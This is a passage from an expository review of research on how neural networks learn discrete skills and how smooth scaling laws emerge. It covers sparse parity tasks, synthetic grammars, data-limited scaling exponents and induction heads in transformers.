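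3. The frequencies with which examples need the quanta follow a power law.

To calculate the loss, they also assume that each example needs only one quantum, and that learning any quantum lowers the loss on its examples from $b$ to $a$. Let $p_k$ be the share of examples that need the $k$th most common quantum:

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},\qquad \zeta(\alpha+1)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

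The number $\alpha$ is positive, and dividing by $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ makes the shares add up to 1. A network with the first $n$ quanta has loss $a$ on the examples that need one of them and loss $b$ on all others, so its average loss is

$$L_n=a\sum_{k\le n}p_k+b\sum_{k>n}p_k=a+(b-a)\sum_{k>n}p_k.$$

The excess over $a$ is therefore proportional to the share of examples that need a skill the network lacks. When $n$ is large, the area under the curve $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ from $n$ onwards approximates the sum. That area is $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$, which gives

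$$L_n-a\approx\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha=1$, $\zeta(2)=\pi^2/6\approx1.645$, and the formula says that a share of about $0.608/n$ of the examples remains unsolved.

| Skills learned | Unsolved examples, exact sum | Unsolved examples, formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.79% | 6.08% |
| 100 | 0.605% | 0.608% |
| 1,000 | 0.0608% | 0.0608% |

If $\alpha$ is 1, learning ten times as many skills reduces the excess loss to a tenth. In the parity experiments $\alpha$ was 0.4, so the same increase would leave about 40% of it.

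Each skill is all or nothing, but a plot of the average loss would show only the first few steps, because each later skill removes a smaller share of the remaining loss. With $\alpha=1$, the first skill removes 61% of the excess loss. The tenth removes 9.5% of what is left at that point, the hundredth 1%, and the thousandth 0.1%.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its size, and the excess loss falls as a power law in size with exponent $\alpha$. For data, they assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples of each skill. If that minimum is 100 and $\alpha=1$, a network can learn about 78 skills from a million examples and about 780 from 100 million. In general, the excess loss falls with the amount of data as a power law with exponent $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. The exponent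 for the number of training steps is the same if the time to learn a skill is proportional to $1/p_k$.

Michaud and colleagues built both the power law and the all-or-nothing tasks into their data, but they did not build in the result that one network learned the tasks separately and roughly in order of frequency. The experiment shows that discrete skills can produce a smooth scaling law, but a smooth law in a language model could have other causes. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might explain language models more simply. When they searched for quanta in a small language model by grouping tokens on which the model's gradients are similar, they found only rough support for the theory.

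### A version with exact learning curves

The quantization model assumes when each skill is learned but doesn't explain how training leads to it. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) supplied an explanation in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, using a model with every parity built in. For each skill $k$, a built-in function returns the right answer ($+1$ or $-1$) on that skill's examples and 0 on all others. Training only sets how strongly the model uses each function.

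This strength is a product of two weights, $R_k=a_kb_k$, which imitates a network with two layers. Take full strength to be 1, measure the loss by squared error, and let both weights start at the same small positive value. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ then gives

$$\frac{dR_k}{dt}=2\eta\,p_k\,R_k(1-R_k).$$

Each weight grows slowly while the other is small, as in the idealized parity network of Barak and colleagues. Growth slows again as $R_k$ approaches 1, because little error remains, and the result is an S-shaped curve. Since $p_k$ multiplies the whole right-hand side, a skill that is half as common takes twice as long both to take off and to rise. Arrival times therefore grow as $1/p_k$, or $k^{\alpha+1}$, as Michaud and colleagues had assumed.

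In this model, skills vary continuously in strength rather than being either present or absent, and a skill's rise looks more sudden the weaker it was at the start. With time measured in units of $1/(2\eta p_k)$, a skill that starts at a strength of 0.001 takes 4.7 units to reach 10% and another 4.4 to reach 90%. A skill that starts at one millionth takes 11.6 units to reach 10%, but still only 4.4 more to reach 90%.

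An ordinary network has to discover the relevant bits, so Nam and colleagues added a constant that slows learning. They fitted it to a two-layer network trained on one skill and used it to predict when networks trained on five skills would acquire each one. The predicted order and times matched the observed ones well. In separate experiments, a network needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons per skill. A small transformer also acquired its skills at times proportional to $k^{\alpha+1}$.

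The model matched the networks less closely in the details. Networks took longer than predicted to master a skill completely, because several neurons contributed to it and some of them learned slowly. As the amount of data increased, skills appeared more abruptly than predicted. The results for width varied considerably between runs, because some networks used neurons for a rare skill before they had learned a more common one.

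### Why a rare skill may wait for a common one

In Nam and colleagues' equations, each skill is learned independently of the others. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two independent parities, one ten times as common as the other. If learning time were proportional to $1/p_k$, the rarer parity would have taken ten times as long to learn. It took only about twice as long, and the network began to make rapid progress on it only after finishing the common one. Liu, Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

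They trace it to the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales the change according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. In the extreme case, every weight moves the same distance and only the sign of its gradient matters.

Suppose a common skill pushes four weights by $+9,-9,+9,-9$ and a rare skill pushes them by $+1,+1,-1,-1$. The sums are $+10,-8,+8,-10$, which have the same signs as the common skill's pushes, so the rare skill has no effect on the update. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's pushes vanish, and the rare skill's small pushes move the weights as far as the large ones did. The second skill then takes as long to learn as the first, however rare it is.

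If this continues down the list, the $n$th skill arrives after a time proportional to $n$. With $\alpha=1$, the tenth skill takes 10 times as long as the first, compared with 100 times in the quantization model. The excess loss then falls with the number of training steps as a power law with exponent $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. (*Physics of Skill Learning* defines $\alpha$ as the whole exponent of the frequencies, so its $\alpha$ equals $\alpha+1$ here, and its formulas $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ and $\alpha-1$ become the two just given.)

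To compare the predictions, Liu and colleagues trained networks on multitask sparse parity with 500 tasks and four settings of Adam. With the settings that performed best, the measured exponents for training steps tended to lie between the two predictions. The exponents for parameters tended to lie in the same range, although both theories predict $\alpha$ for those. The exponents also changed with the settings of Adam. The quantization model therefore does not predict the exponents correctly without an account of the optimizer, even on a task that satisfies its assumptions about the data.

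Published results for language models do not settle which theory is more accurate. In DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study, the original fit gave exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, while a later fit to the same results gave 0.34 and 0.37. Given 0.34 for parameters, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, which is closer to the original fit, and the domino model predicts 0.34, which is closer to the later one.

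### Skills built from other skills

Many real skills depend on others, as multiplying long numbers depends on adding, but in multitask sparse parity, learning one task doesn't help with any other. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, therefore allowed several control bits to be on at once. The answer is the parity of all the bits that belong to the active tasks. They call this compositional multitask sparse parity.

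The main experiment had four basic tasks, each with four relevant bits out of 64, and one composite task that required the parity of all sixteen relevant bits. Of 40 networks trained on the basic and composite tasks together, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, and most of these needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion examples.

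This task is so hard to learn directly because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, compared with only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that already computes the four small parities can get the composite answer by taking the parity of those four results. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark suggest that the first hidden layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. In support of this, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 compared with 19).

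Related tasks can help in other artificial settings too. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on eight integer tasks. It could then learn from twenty examples to give a number's predecessor with 72% accuracy. When they left out the successor task, accuracy was only 17%, though leaving it out also changed how often the network saw the other tasks.

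Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark then asked whether each skill occupies its own part of the network. They trained networks on two composite tasks, each with its own basic tasks, and deleted the neurons that mattered least for one composite task. This often failed to remove the other cleanly, because the network regained some ability on it after a little retraining. The two tasks were much more entangled with some random seeds than with others. Further training with a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero separated them. A network can therefore learn a skill in one abrupt step without storing it in a separate component that researchers can find and remove.

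They also tried pruning a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to make a smaller model specialized in Python code. They deleted neurons and other components, then retrained the model on Python. For a given size and amount of data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model's outputs. But after moderate retraining, deleting components at random worked about as well as deleting those with the least estimated effect on Python. The experiment gives no sign of a separate set of Python neurons, although a better way of choosing components might still find one.

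These language-model experiments did not test whether a model needs broad training to learn a narrow skill (the curriculum effect). Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark describe their parity task as fairly contrived and note that specialized systems, such as those in self-driving cars, learn without broad training on text.

### When frequency overrides the prerequisite

A composite skill could also be more common than the skills it builds on. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) make frequency and dependence conflict in a task they call hierarchical sparse parity.

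They first ran a version without hierarchy, using 64 two-bit parities with frequencies proportional to $1/k$. The loss on each parity dropped sharply at its own time, while the weighted average loss declined over a period 22.6 times as long as the median drop. The model generally learned more common tasks first, with a rank correlation of $-0.80$ between frequency and learning time, where $-1$ would mean a perfect order. In four further runs with new initial weights or a new assignment of frequencies to tasks, the correlation ranged from $-0.77$ to $-0.63$. Frequency is a good but imperfect guide to the order of learning, even among tasks of the same form and size.

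In the hierarchical version, tasks form trees. The answer to a root task is the parity of two bits. Every other task combines its own two-bit parity with its parent task's answer using NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network is given the bits, an arbitrary label for the task and the right answer, but no information about the tree.

Unlike with a parity, learning just one input of a NAND lowers the loss. A network that has learned neither input can do no better than give 1 a probability of 3/4, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. If it learns one input, it can be certain that the answer is 1 whenever that input is 0. When that input is 1, the answer depends on the unknown input and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average loss is half a bit. Minniti and colleagues observed this stepwise drop in a run with 32 composite tasks. On one task, the network learned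 the first ingredient by step 750, its loss stayed near half a bit for more than 10,000 steps, and then it solved the task. Whether partly learning a skill lowers the loss therefore depends on how the skill's ingredients combine.

Minniti and colleagues propose that the time to acquire a missing skill $q$ is

$$T_q\propto\frac{\kappa_q(I)}{p_q},$$

where $p_q$ is the share of examples that need the skill, and $\kappa_q(I)$ is how hard it is to learn for a network that already has the set of skills $I$. Suppose, for illustration, that a parent task has difficulty 1 and its child has difficulty 3 if the network learns it directly. If the child is twice as common, its time is $3/2$ and the parent comes first. If the child is five times as common, its time is $3/5$ and the network learns it before the parent.

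The experiments showed this reversal. When the child task was 1.1 times as common as its parent, the network learned the child first in 0 of 96 cases. At twice the frequency it did so in 7 cases, and at five times the frequency in 73. In a deeper tree, each additional level lengthened learning time by only about 14% after adjustment for frequency. Dependence in this task slows learning modestly, and high frequency can outweigh that delay. By contrast, no network learned the sixteen-bit parity without its components.

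Minniti and colleagues have not tested the theory on natural language, but they did try to recover discrete units from a small transformer that learned to turn numerals such as 346 into English words. They estimated how much each stretch of training helped each example, then approximated these estimates with a few units. An example either needs a unit or does not, and a unit can only help. On held-out examples, the units accounted for 45 to 53% of the squared variation, depending on the layer, while the same number of components without these restrictions accounted for 75 to 79%. On-or-off units therefore leave out a substantial part of what happens during training, even when the task's rule is compact and fully known.

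### Rare skills in small networks

The quantization model treats a network's size as storage space for a certain number of quanta. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found that competition between common and rare tasks also affects what a network can retain while it trains. The paper used a mixture of 32 regression tasks, in which a network predicts numbers instead of parities. To solve each task, the network has to represent several features of the input, some more important than others. The tasks share one hidden layer, whose width limits how many features the network can represent.

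Huang and colleagues proved that a network of limited width does best by keeping the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency times the feature's importance. Suppose that task A makes up 95% of the data and task B 5%, and that each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of A have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the first feature of B has 0.05. A network with room for four features should use them all for A, although it could represent much of B if B were its only task. In the experiments, wider networks likewise did better on the rare tasks, and training the narrow ones ten times longer did not help.

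Width also affected whether a network kept what it had learned. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presented its examples in a single batch, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned a little from each batch but lost it before the next one, because updates for the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well enough that those updates were weak, so the networks retained what they learned from each batch and could build on it.

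To see whether this also happens in pretraining, they inserted artificial tasks into the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each example consisted of two arbitrary symbols and an answer. In one task, the answer depended on which symbol came first in a hidden order. In the other, it depended on their sum in modular arithmetic. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

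Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, including how to answer unseen pairs. Some of them showed grokking on modular addition when examples were frequent. The same model learned the comparison task earlier when examples of it were more common. When the total number of examples stayed fixed but they were bunched at longer intervals, the loss was higher, as in the regression experiments. The gradients from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction the comparison task needed in a model with 20 million parameters, but there was almost no overlap in a model with a billion.

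This evidence is more directly relevant to language models than the other experiments in this section, because the artificial tasks had to compete with natural text. But the skills were artificial and unrelated to the rest of the text. Huang and colleagues varied only the frequency of the tasks, because they had no good way to define the complexity of a natural task, and they did not test models larger than 4 billion parameters.

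### Four predictions for language models

The first prediction is that models acquire skills discretely, so the loss on examples that need the same skill should stay nearly flat and then drop. A gradual curve does not refute this by itself, because the examples may be "polygenic", Michaud and colleagues' term for examples that need several quanta, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, since enough small steps can approximate any smooth decline. For a fair test, researchers have to define the skill before looking at the learning curve, and they need closely spaced checkpoints and several seeds. They should examine each seed separately, because averaging runs in which the drop comes at different times would make the loss appear to fall gradually.

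The theories also predict that a model learns common skills before rare ones of similar difficulty. The parity results suggest a strong correlation between frequency and learning order but no strict order, so a few exceptions in a language model would be only weak evidence against the prediction. In natural text, common skills may also be easier, so a correlation alone cannot show whether a model learns them earlier because they are common or because they are easy. Changing how often a skill occurs in the training data, as Huang and colleagues did with their inserted tasks, would be more informative. If a model did not learn a natural skill earlier when it was made several times as common, the prediction would fail.

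A model should also learn prerequisites first. Measuring the order in which language models learn skills can show whether components usually come before composites, but order alone does not establish that one skill depends on another, because the component may just be more common or easier. A better experiment, suggested by compositional parity, is to remove the component from the training data and see whether the model still learns the composite. Hierarchical parity shows that we should expect exceptions to the order where the composite is much more common than its component. Exceptions that frequency does not explain would be evidence against the theory of Minniti and colleagues.

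Finally, the theory implies that a model keeps the skills it acquires. Michaud and colleagues do not list permanence as a separate assumption, but in their model further training or a larger network only adds quanta. Permanence fails in some of the toy experiments. In the run with 32 composite tasks, the network solved all of them perfectly at its best checkpoint but only 28 at the last one. In larger runs, Minniti and colleagues saw networks temporarily forget tasks and then recover them. In a simplified model from *Physics of Skill Learning*, where skills outnumber the dimensions available to represent them, performance on a skill can rise and later fall. A language model that loses a skill for good would contradict permanence more clearly than one whose accuracy dips at a single checkpoint. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that such losses are most likely among rare skills in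 small models, because updates from the rest of the text can overwrite them.

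## Synthetic grammars: closer to language, still fully known

In a mixture of parities, a control bit specifies which task the network should do. Text has no such labels, and its parts combine, so the same phrase can be the subject of one sentence and the object of the next. Synthetic grammars let researchers study how networks learn from strings like this while knowing every rule that generates them.

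### A grammar in seven rules

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing abstract symbols (nonterminals) with other symbols until only words (terminals) remain. It is context-free because a rule applies to a symbol regardless of the symbols around it. In a probabilistic grammar, each rule also has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each nonterminal add up to 1. In the example below, S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase, N for a noun and V for a verb.

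| Nonterminal | Possible replacements |
|---|---|
| S | NP V (1.0) |
| NP | the N (0.6), or the N near NP (0.4) |
| N | dog (0.5), or cat (0.5) |
| V | sleeps (0.5), or barks (0.5) |

One possible series of choices is

$$\text{S}\to\text{NP V}\to\text{the N near NP V}\to\text{the N near the N V}\to\text{the dog near the cat sleeps.}$$

This sentence has a probability of $0.4\times0.6\times0.5^3=0.03$.

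The string has a hierarchy that a parity lacks. The noun phrase "the dog near the cat" contains a smaller one, and the verb goes with the whole phrase rather than with "the cat" beside it. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues point out in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) that such grammars can produce dependencies over unlimited distances, unlike simpler generators such as Markov processes. The parts are also reusable, since the same rules build a noun phrase wherever it occurs.

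Like a language model, the network learns to predict each next token, and even partial knowledge lowers its loss. After "the dog near the cat", a network that spreads its guesses evenly over the six words of this language has a loss of 1.79. If it has learned only that a noun is always followed by "near", "sleeps" or "barks", its loss falls to 1.10. Knowing the exact probabilities lowers it slightly further, to 1.09.

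### Grammar before facts

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) built such a language with two layers of rules to see in what order a network learns them. The first layer, a probabilistic grammar, produces a sequence of parts of speech, such as adjective, subject, verb. The second layer, the type constraints, limits which words can fill these places together. In English terms, a man or a lawyer can walk, but a telephone cannot.

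The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Relative constraints determined which subjects and objects could go with a verb, and descriptive constraints determined which descriptions fit an entity. Each entity appeared in training with only 15% of the descriptions valid for its class, so many valid pairs were missing from the training data.

A two-layer transformer received fresh strings at every step. Most of the training was generating sentences, one tenth was unscrambling (putting shuffled words back in order), and another tenth was composing sentences from given words.

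The network produced grammatical sentences after about 100 iterations. At around 1,000 iterations, just as grammaticality first reached its maximum, accuracy on the relative constraints jumped from almost zero to almost perfect. Shortly afterwards, the network suddenly improved at unscrambling and at composing sentences from given words, mainly on sentences that required no knowledge of descriptions. The total loss was smoother, but the losses on the separate tasks also fell at these points, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the sudden improvements.

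Accuracy on the descriptive constraints stayed slightly above the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give. After roughly 10,000 iterations it began to climb steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, without a sudden jump, and it reached 30 to 35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that memorizing pairs from the training data could yield about 15%, and 20% at best, so the network must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

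Lubana and colleagues call these changes emergence, though the changes occur within one training run rather than between models of different sizes. Their definition requires performance on several tasks to improve at once because the network has learned a regularity the tasks share.

### Percolation in plain steps

Lubana and colleagues explain the late improvement with percolation theory, which describes when scattered links join into one large network. Their argument has four steps.

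1. Draw the entities on one side and the properties on the other, and link an entity to a property once the network has seen them together. This is a bipartite graph.
2. Links allow inferences. If a man can walk and eat, and a lawyer can eat, then a path runs from "lawyer" through "eat" and "man" to "walk", and the network may infer that a lawyer can walk.
3. With few links, most entities and properties lie in small separate clusters, and no path connects most of the unseen pairs. Each new link can merge two clusters.
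4. At a critical density, one cluster suddenly grows to cover a large part of the graph. From then on, the network can infer many pairs it has not seen.

A rough calculation gives the critical density. Suppose there are $|E|$ entities and $|K|$ properties, and each possible link is present with probability $p$. An entity then has about $p|K|$ properties, and each of these leads to about $p|E|$ other entities. A cluster keeps growing if each entity leads to more than one new entity, that is, if $p^2|E||K|>1$. The threshold is therefore

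$$p_c\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{|E||K|}},$$

which corresponds to $\sqrt{|E||K|}$ links. If links accumulate steadily during training, the time of the improvement should grow with the square root of the number of properties.

To test this, Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800. The theory predicts that the improvement on descriptive constraints comes about 1.6 times as late with the largest number as with the smallest. The curves did line up when the researchers divided the number of iterations by the square root of the number of properties. The number of properties did not affect when the network learned grammar and relative constraints, as we would expect if it learns those rules independently of the descriptions.

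The theory predicts how the start of generalization shifts, but not when it occurs. With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 links. About a quarter of the sentences in each batch of 128 contain a description, so the network would see that many pairs within about 130 iterations, long before it began to generalize. The network may need to see a pair several times before the link counts toward the threshold, but the theory doesn't specify how many.

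It also failed to predict the shift in unscrambling. The time the network took to begin unscrambling descriptive sentences grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so the same change in the language would multiply that time by about 4.2. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this exponent and call the overall match qualitative. They propose looking for similar regularities in Pythia's checkpoints, but did not test any pretrained model.

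### What a transformer represents when it parses

A network might produce correct sentences without representing the structure of the grammar. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) looked for that structure inside transformers the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They designed grammars seven levels deep that produce strings of up to 729 tokens and are hard to parse. For example, in one grammar, the symbol 9 can become 1 2 1 and the symbol 8 can become 1 2. The tokens 1 2 1 could therefore be a complete 9, or an 8 followed by the start of another symbol.

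The networks learned to generate and complete strings that usually obeyed the rules. The hardest grammar allows more than $10^{80}$ strings, and the networks' output was too varied for them to have memorized a small set. Networks that represented the distance between tokens did better on the harder grammars than the original GPT-2 design, which represents each token's position by number.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a particular piece of information from a network's internal signals by doing little more than weighting and adding them. For each token, the probes had to identify which nonterminals it came from and where the stretch of text belonging to each nonterminal ended. They did this almost perfectly, although the network was trained only on strings and never on the trees behind them. Networks like BERT, which learn by filling in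 masked tokens, encoded this information less well.

The attention patterns offered a clue to how the networks use the structure. At the end of a phrase, the networks often attended to the ends of the nearest completed phrases, even those hundreds of tokens earlier. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the networks do something similar to dynamic programming, a standard parsing method that combines the analyses of adjacent stretches into the analysis of a longer one. The evidence that the networks represent the structure is stronger than the evidence that they use such an algorithm, because a probe can show that information is present but not how the network uses it.

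It is uncertain whether language models parse English this way. Allen-Zhu and Li chose neatly layered grammars to get the clearest possible results, and do not claim that their findings cover all context-free grammars. They judged a grammar derived from parsed English sentences to be too easy for their purpose. Its sentences average 28 tokens and contain little local ambiguity, and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters could learn it. A language model may therefore handle English syntax with shortcuts that would fail on the artificial grammars.

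After training on strings that contained some errors, the networks in these experiments seemed to switch between a mode that makes grammatical mistakes and one that does not. Allen-Zhu and Li observed the same switching in Llama and GPT-3, but this similarity in behaviour does not show that these language models share a mechanism with the networks.

### How much data it takes to look further back

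Allen-Zhu and Li studied networks that had finished learning a grammar. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) studied how much data that learning takes. They used the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of grammars simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each level of the grammar has its own $v$ symbols. Every symbol above the bottom level turns into $s$ symbols on the level below, by one of $m$ equally likely rules, and no two symbols can produce the same sequence there. The network has to predict the last token of a string from the others.

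A token correlates less with the last token when their nearest common ancestor is higher up the tree. With $s=2$, the last two tokens come directly from the same symbol and are strongly correlated. The two tokens before them share only a higher ancestor with the last token, so more random choices separate them from it and the correlation is weaker. Each additional level divides the correlation by $m$.

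A training set of $P$ examples gives only an estimate of each correlation, with a random error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{P}$. To detect a correlation that is $m$ times weaker, a learner therefore needs $m^2$ times as many examples. Ignoring a factor that is the same at every level, the number of examples needed at level $\ell$ is

$$P_\ell\approx v\,m^{2\ell-1}.$$

The table shows the full formula applied to one of their grammars, which has three levels, 32 symbols per level and eight rules per symbol. The last column gives the average number of tokens still possible in the final position for a learner that makes perfect use of that much context.

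| Preceding tokens used | Examples needed | Possible last tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 32 |
| 1 | about 340 | 8.7 |
| 3 | about 22,000 | 3.1 |
| 7 | about 1.4 million | 1.7 |

A learner that counted strings would need far more data, because this grammar has about 67 million strings of eight tokens. A learner can instead use correlations. Two pairs of tokens that come from the same hidden symbol have the same correlations with the last token, so the learner can group them, treat them as one symbol, and repeat the process one level higher. Similarly, someone learning English could notice that "the dog" and "a cat" precede the same kinds of words.

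When Cagnetta and Wyart trained transformers on datasets of different sizes, the test loss fell in steps near the predicted sizes. Networks that could see only part of the string stopped improving at the corresponding step. These steps appear when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, not as breakthroughs within a single run.

Cagnetta and Wyart also checked whether the networks had grouped tokens as the theory assumes. They replaced a group of tokens with another that the same hidden symbol could have produced. In convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring tokens layer by layer, some internal signals stopped changing under this replacement at about the predicted amount of data, but still changed when the hidden symbol did. These networks therefore represented the symbol without the details of the tokens below it. But there is no proof that gradient training must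 follow this route.

### From grammars to text

Cagnetta and Wyart do not expect the steps to carry over to natural text. They attribute the steps to assumptions that real text violates, such as a tree of fixed shape and equally likely rules. They conjecture that the relation between data and distance still holds, so that a model trained on $P$ examples can use context only as far back as the correlations remain detectable.

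They tested it on Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles, split into single characters. In the Shakespeare text, correlations fell as distance to the power $-1.4$, so doubling the useful context should take about seven times as much data. Transformers with short context windows did stop improving earlier than those with long ones. Their loss curves coincided when rescaled using the exponent measured from the correlations. Cagnetta and Wyart still had to measure the slope of the loss curve from the trained models.

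Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derived that slope as well. Suppose that the strongest correlation between tokens $n$ positions apart falls as $n^{-\beta}$. It stays above the noise up to the distance

$$n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

Let $H_n$ be the lowest loss that any predictor could reach from the last $n$ tokens, and suppose that it approaches its limit $H_\infty$ as $n^{-\gamma}$. If a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, its remaining excess loss comes from the context beyond $n^*$. Substituting $n^*$ for $n$ gives

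$$L(P)-H_\infty\propto (n^*)^{-\gamma}\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents, which are properties of the text, on TinyStories (simple stories) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). They trained GPT-2-style transformers on increasing amounts of each dataset and fitted the slope of the best losses. The last column gives 95% intervals for fits to the first eight points.

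| Text | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | Exponent in trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.173 to 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

Ten times as much data reduces the excess loss to 65% of its previous value if the exponent is 0.185, and to 72% if it is 0.141. The theory correctly predicted the slower improvement on WikiText. It also predicted that the loss curves for different context lengths would coincide after rescaling by the measured exponents, and they roughly did for the GPT-2-style models.

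### Why a computed exponent counts for more

A resemblance between two smooth power laws is weak evidence that they share a cause. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work that finds such laws even in models trained on random walks, whose data contains no explicit power law. The formula $\gamma/(2\beta)$ is a stronger test because it has no parameter left to adjust once the two exponents are known, so it could easily have given the wrong slope. Simon and colleagues likewise want a theory of deep learning to make quantitative claims that simple, repeatable measurements can confirm or refute.

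The test depended partly on the models, though. Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\beta$ directly from token counts, but counting word sequences can't give reliable values of $H_n$ for long contexts, so they estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of well-trained models at different context lengths. This isn't circular, because they then predicted how loss changes with the amount of data, and different architectures gave consistent values of $\gamma$.

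The evidence is also weaker for natural text than the table suggests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so WikiText is the only human-written text in this test. For WikiText, the central estimate of $\gamma$ is based on three points and that of $\beta$ on six, so the predicted range is wide. On TinyStories, the interval shifts down to 0.149 to 0.175 when the fit includes twelve points. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the useful context approaches the length of the model's window. They also found that, for a Llama-style model on TinyStories, the rescaled curves coincided best with a $\beta$ of 0.6 to 0.7, well below the measured value, but they do not explain why.

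Even the largest datasets in these experiments let models use only a few tens of tokens of context. It is unknown whether the law holds for models that train on trillions of tokens and read 100,000 or more at once. The law also applies only when the amount of data, rather than the size of the model, limits training. It is not a limit for every architecture, since convolutional networks can learn the artificial hierarchies from less data than the theory predicts because they apply the same weights at every position.

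The formula uses only the two rates of decay, so its successful prediction does not show that text comes from a grammar. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) tested a hierarchical description of text more directly. Its tree-grams predict the next token by merging neighbouring tokens, then merging the results, and so on up a tree. They learn the hidden features from text instead of following rules fixed in advance. On TinyStories, tree-grams came close to the lowest achievable loss for contexts of up to about eight tokens. With longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens tested, they fell behind deep transformers of the same size. Longer passages may have structure that such trees miss, but Das and colleagues caution that they may not have found the best way to train their models.

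## Sharp steps beneath the smooth loss of pretrained models

Researchers can use the statistics of a text to predict how fast a model's loss falls, but not to tell whether the fall consists of separate steps. Because they have no list of the skills needed to predict natural text, they have either picked one computation inside a network and recorded when it formed, or searched for groups of examples whose loss changes in the same way.

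### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

The best-known breakthrough in language models involves copying. A transformer has units called attention heads, each with its own way of selecting which earlier tokens to take information from. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a kind called an induction head. If token B immediately followed token A earlier in the text, and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next.

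This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies into each position information about the token before it. The second, the induction head, attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token there. For example, "Mrs Dursley" appears early in the first Harry Potter book, so at the next "Mrs" the head attends to "Dursley" and copies it. The rule works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't help.

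A model with such heads should predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. The researchers tested this by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, and roughly 0.4 nats from about 5 billion tokens onwards. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage. Induction heads formed in the same period of training, and the aggregate loss briefly fell faster, which left a bump in the curve. A one-layer model, which cannot chain two heads together, developed no induction heads, showed no bump, and gained little from longer context.

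The loss on individual tokens changed as a copying rule would predict. During the window, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the passage. They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

How sudden this was depends on how training is measured. For large models, the window covers perhaps 1 to 2% of training, but the amount of text the model has seen doubles during it. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for the largest models, so two changes that appear simultaneous may have happened some time apart.

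Their evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is much better for small models. In one experiment, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix information about the previous token into the current one, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use their context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In another experiment, they removed heads from trained models of up to six layers. In models with only attention layers, induction heads provided almost all of the benefit from context. Standard transformers also have layers of ordinary neurons. In small models of this type, removing induction heads reduced the benefit, but the researchers could not be sure that the heads accounted for most of it.

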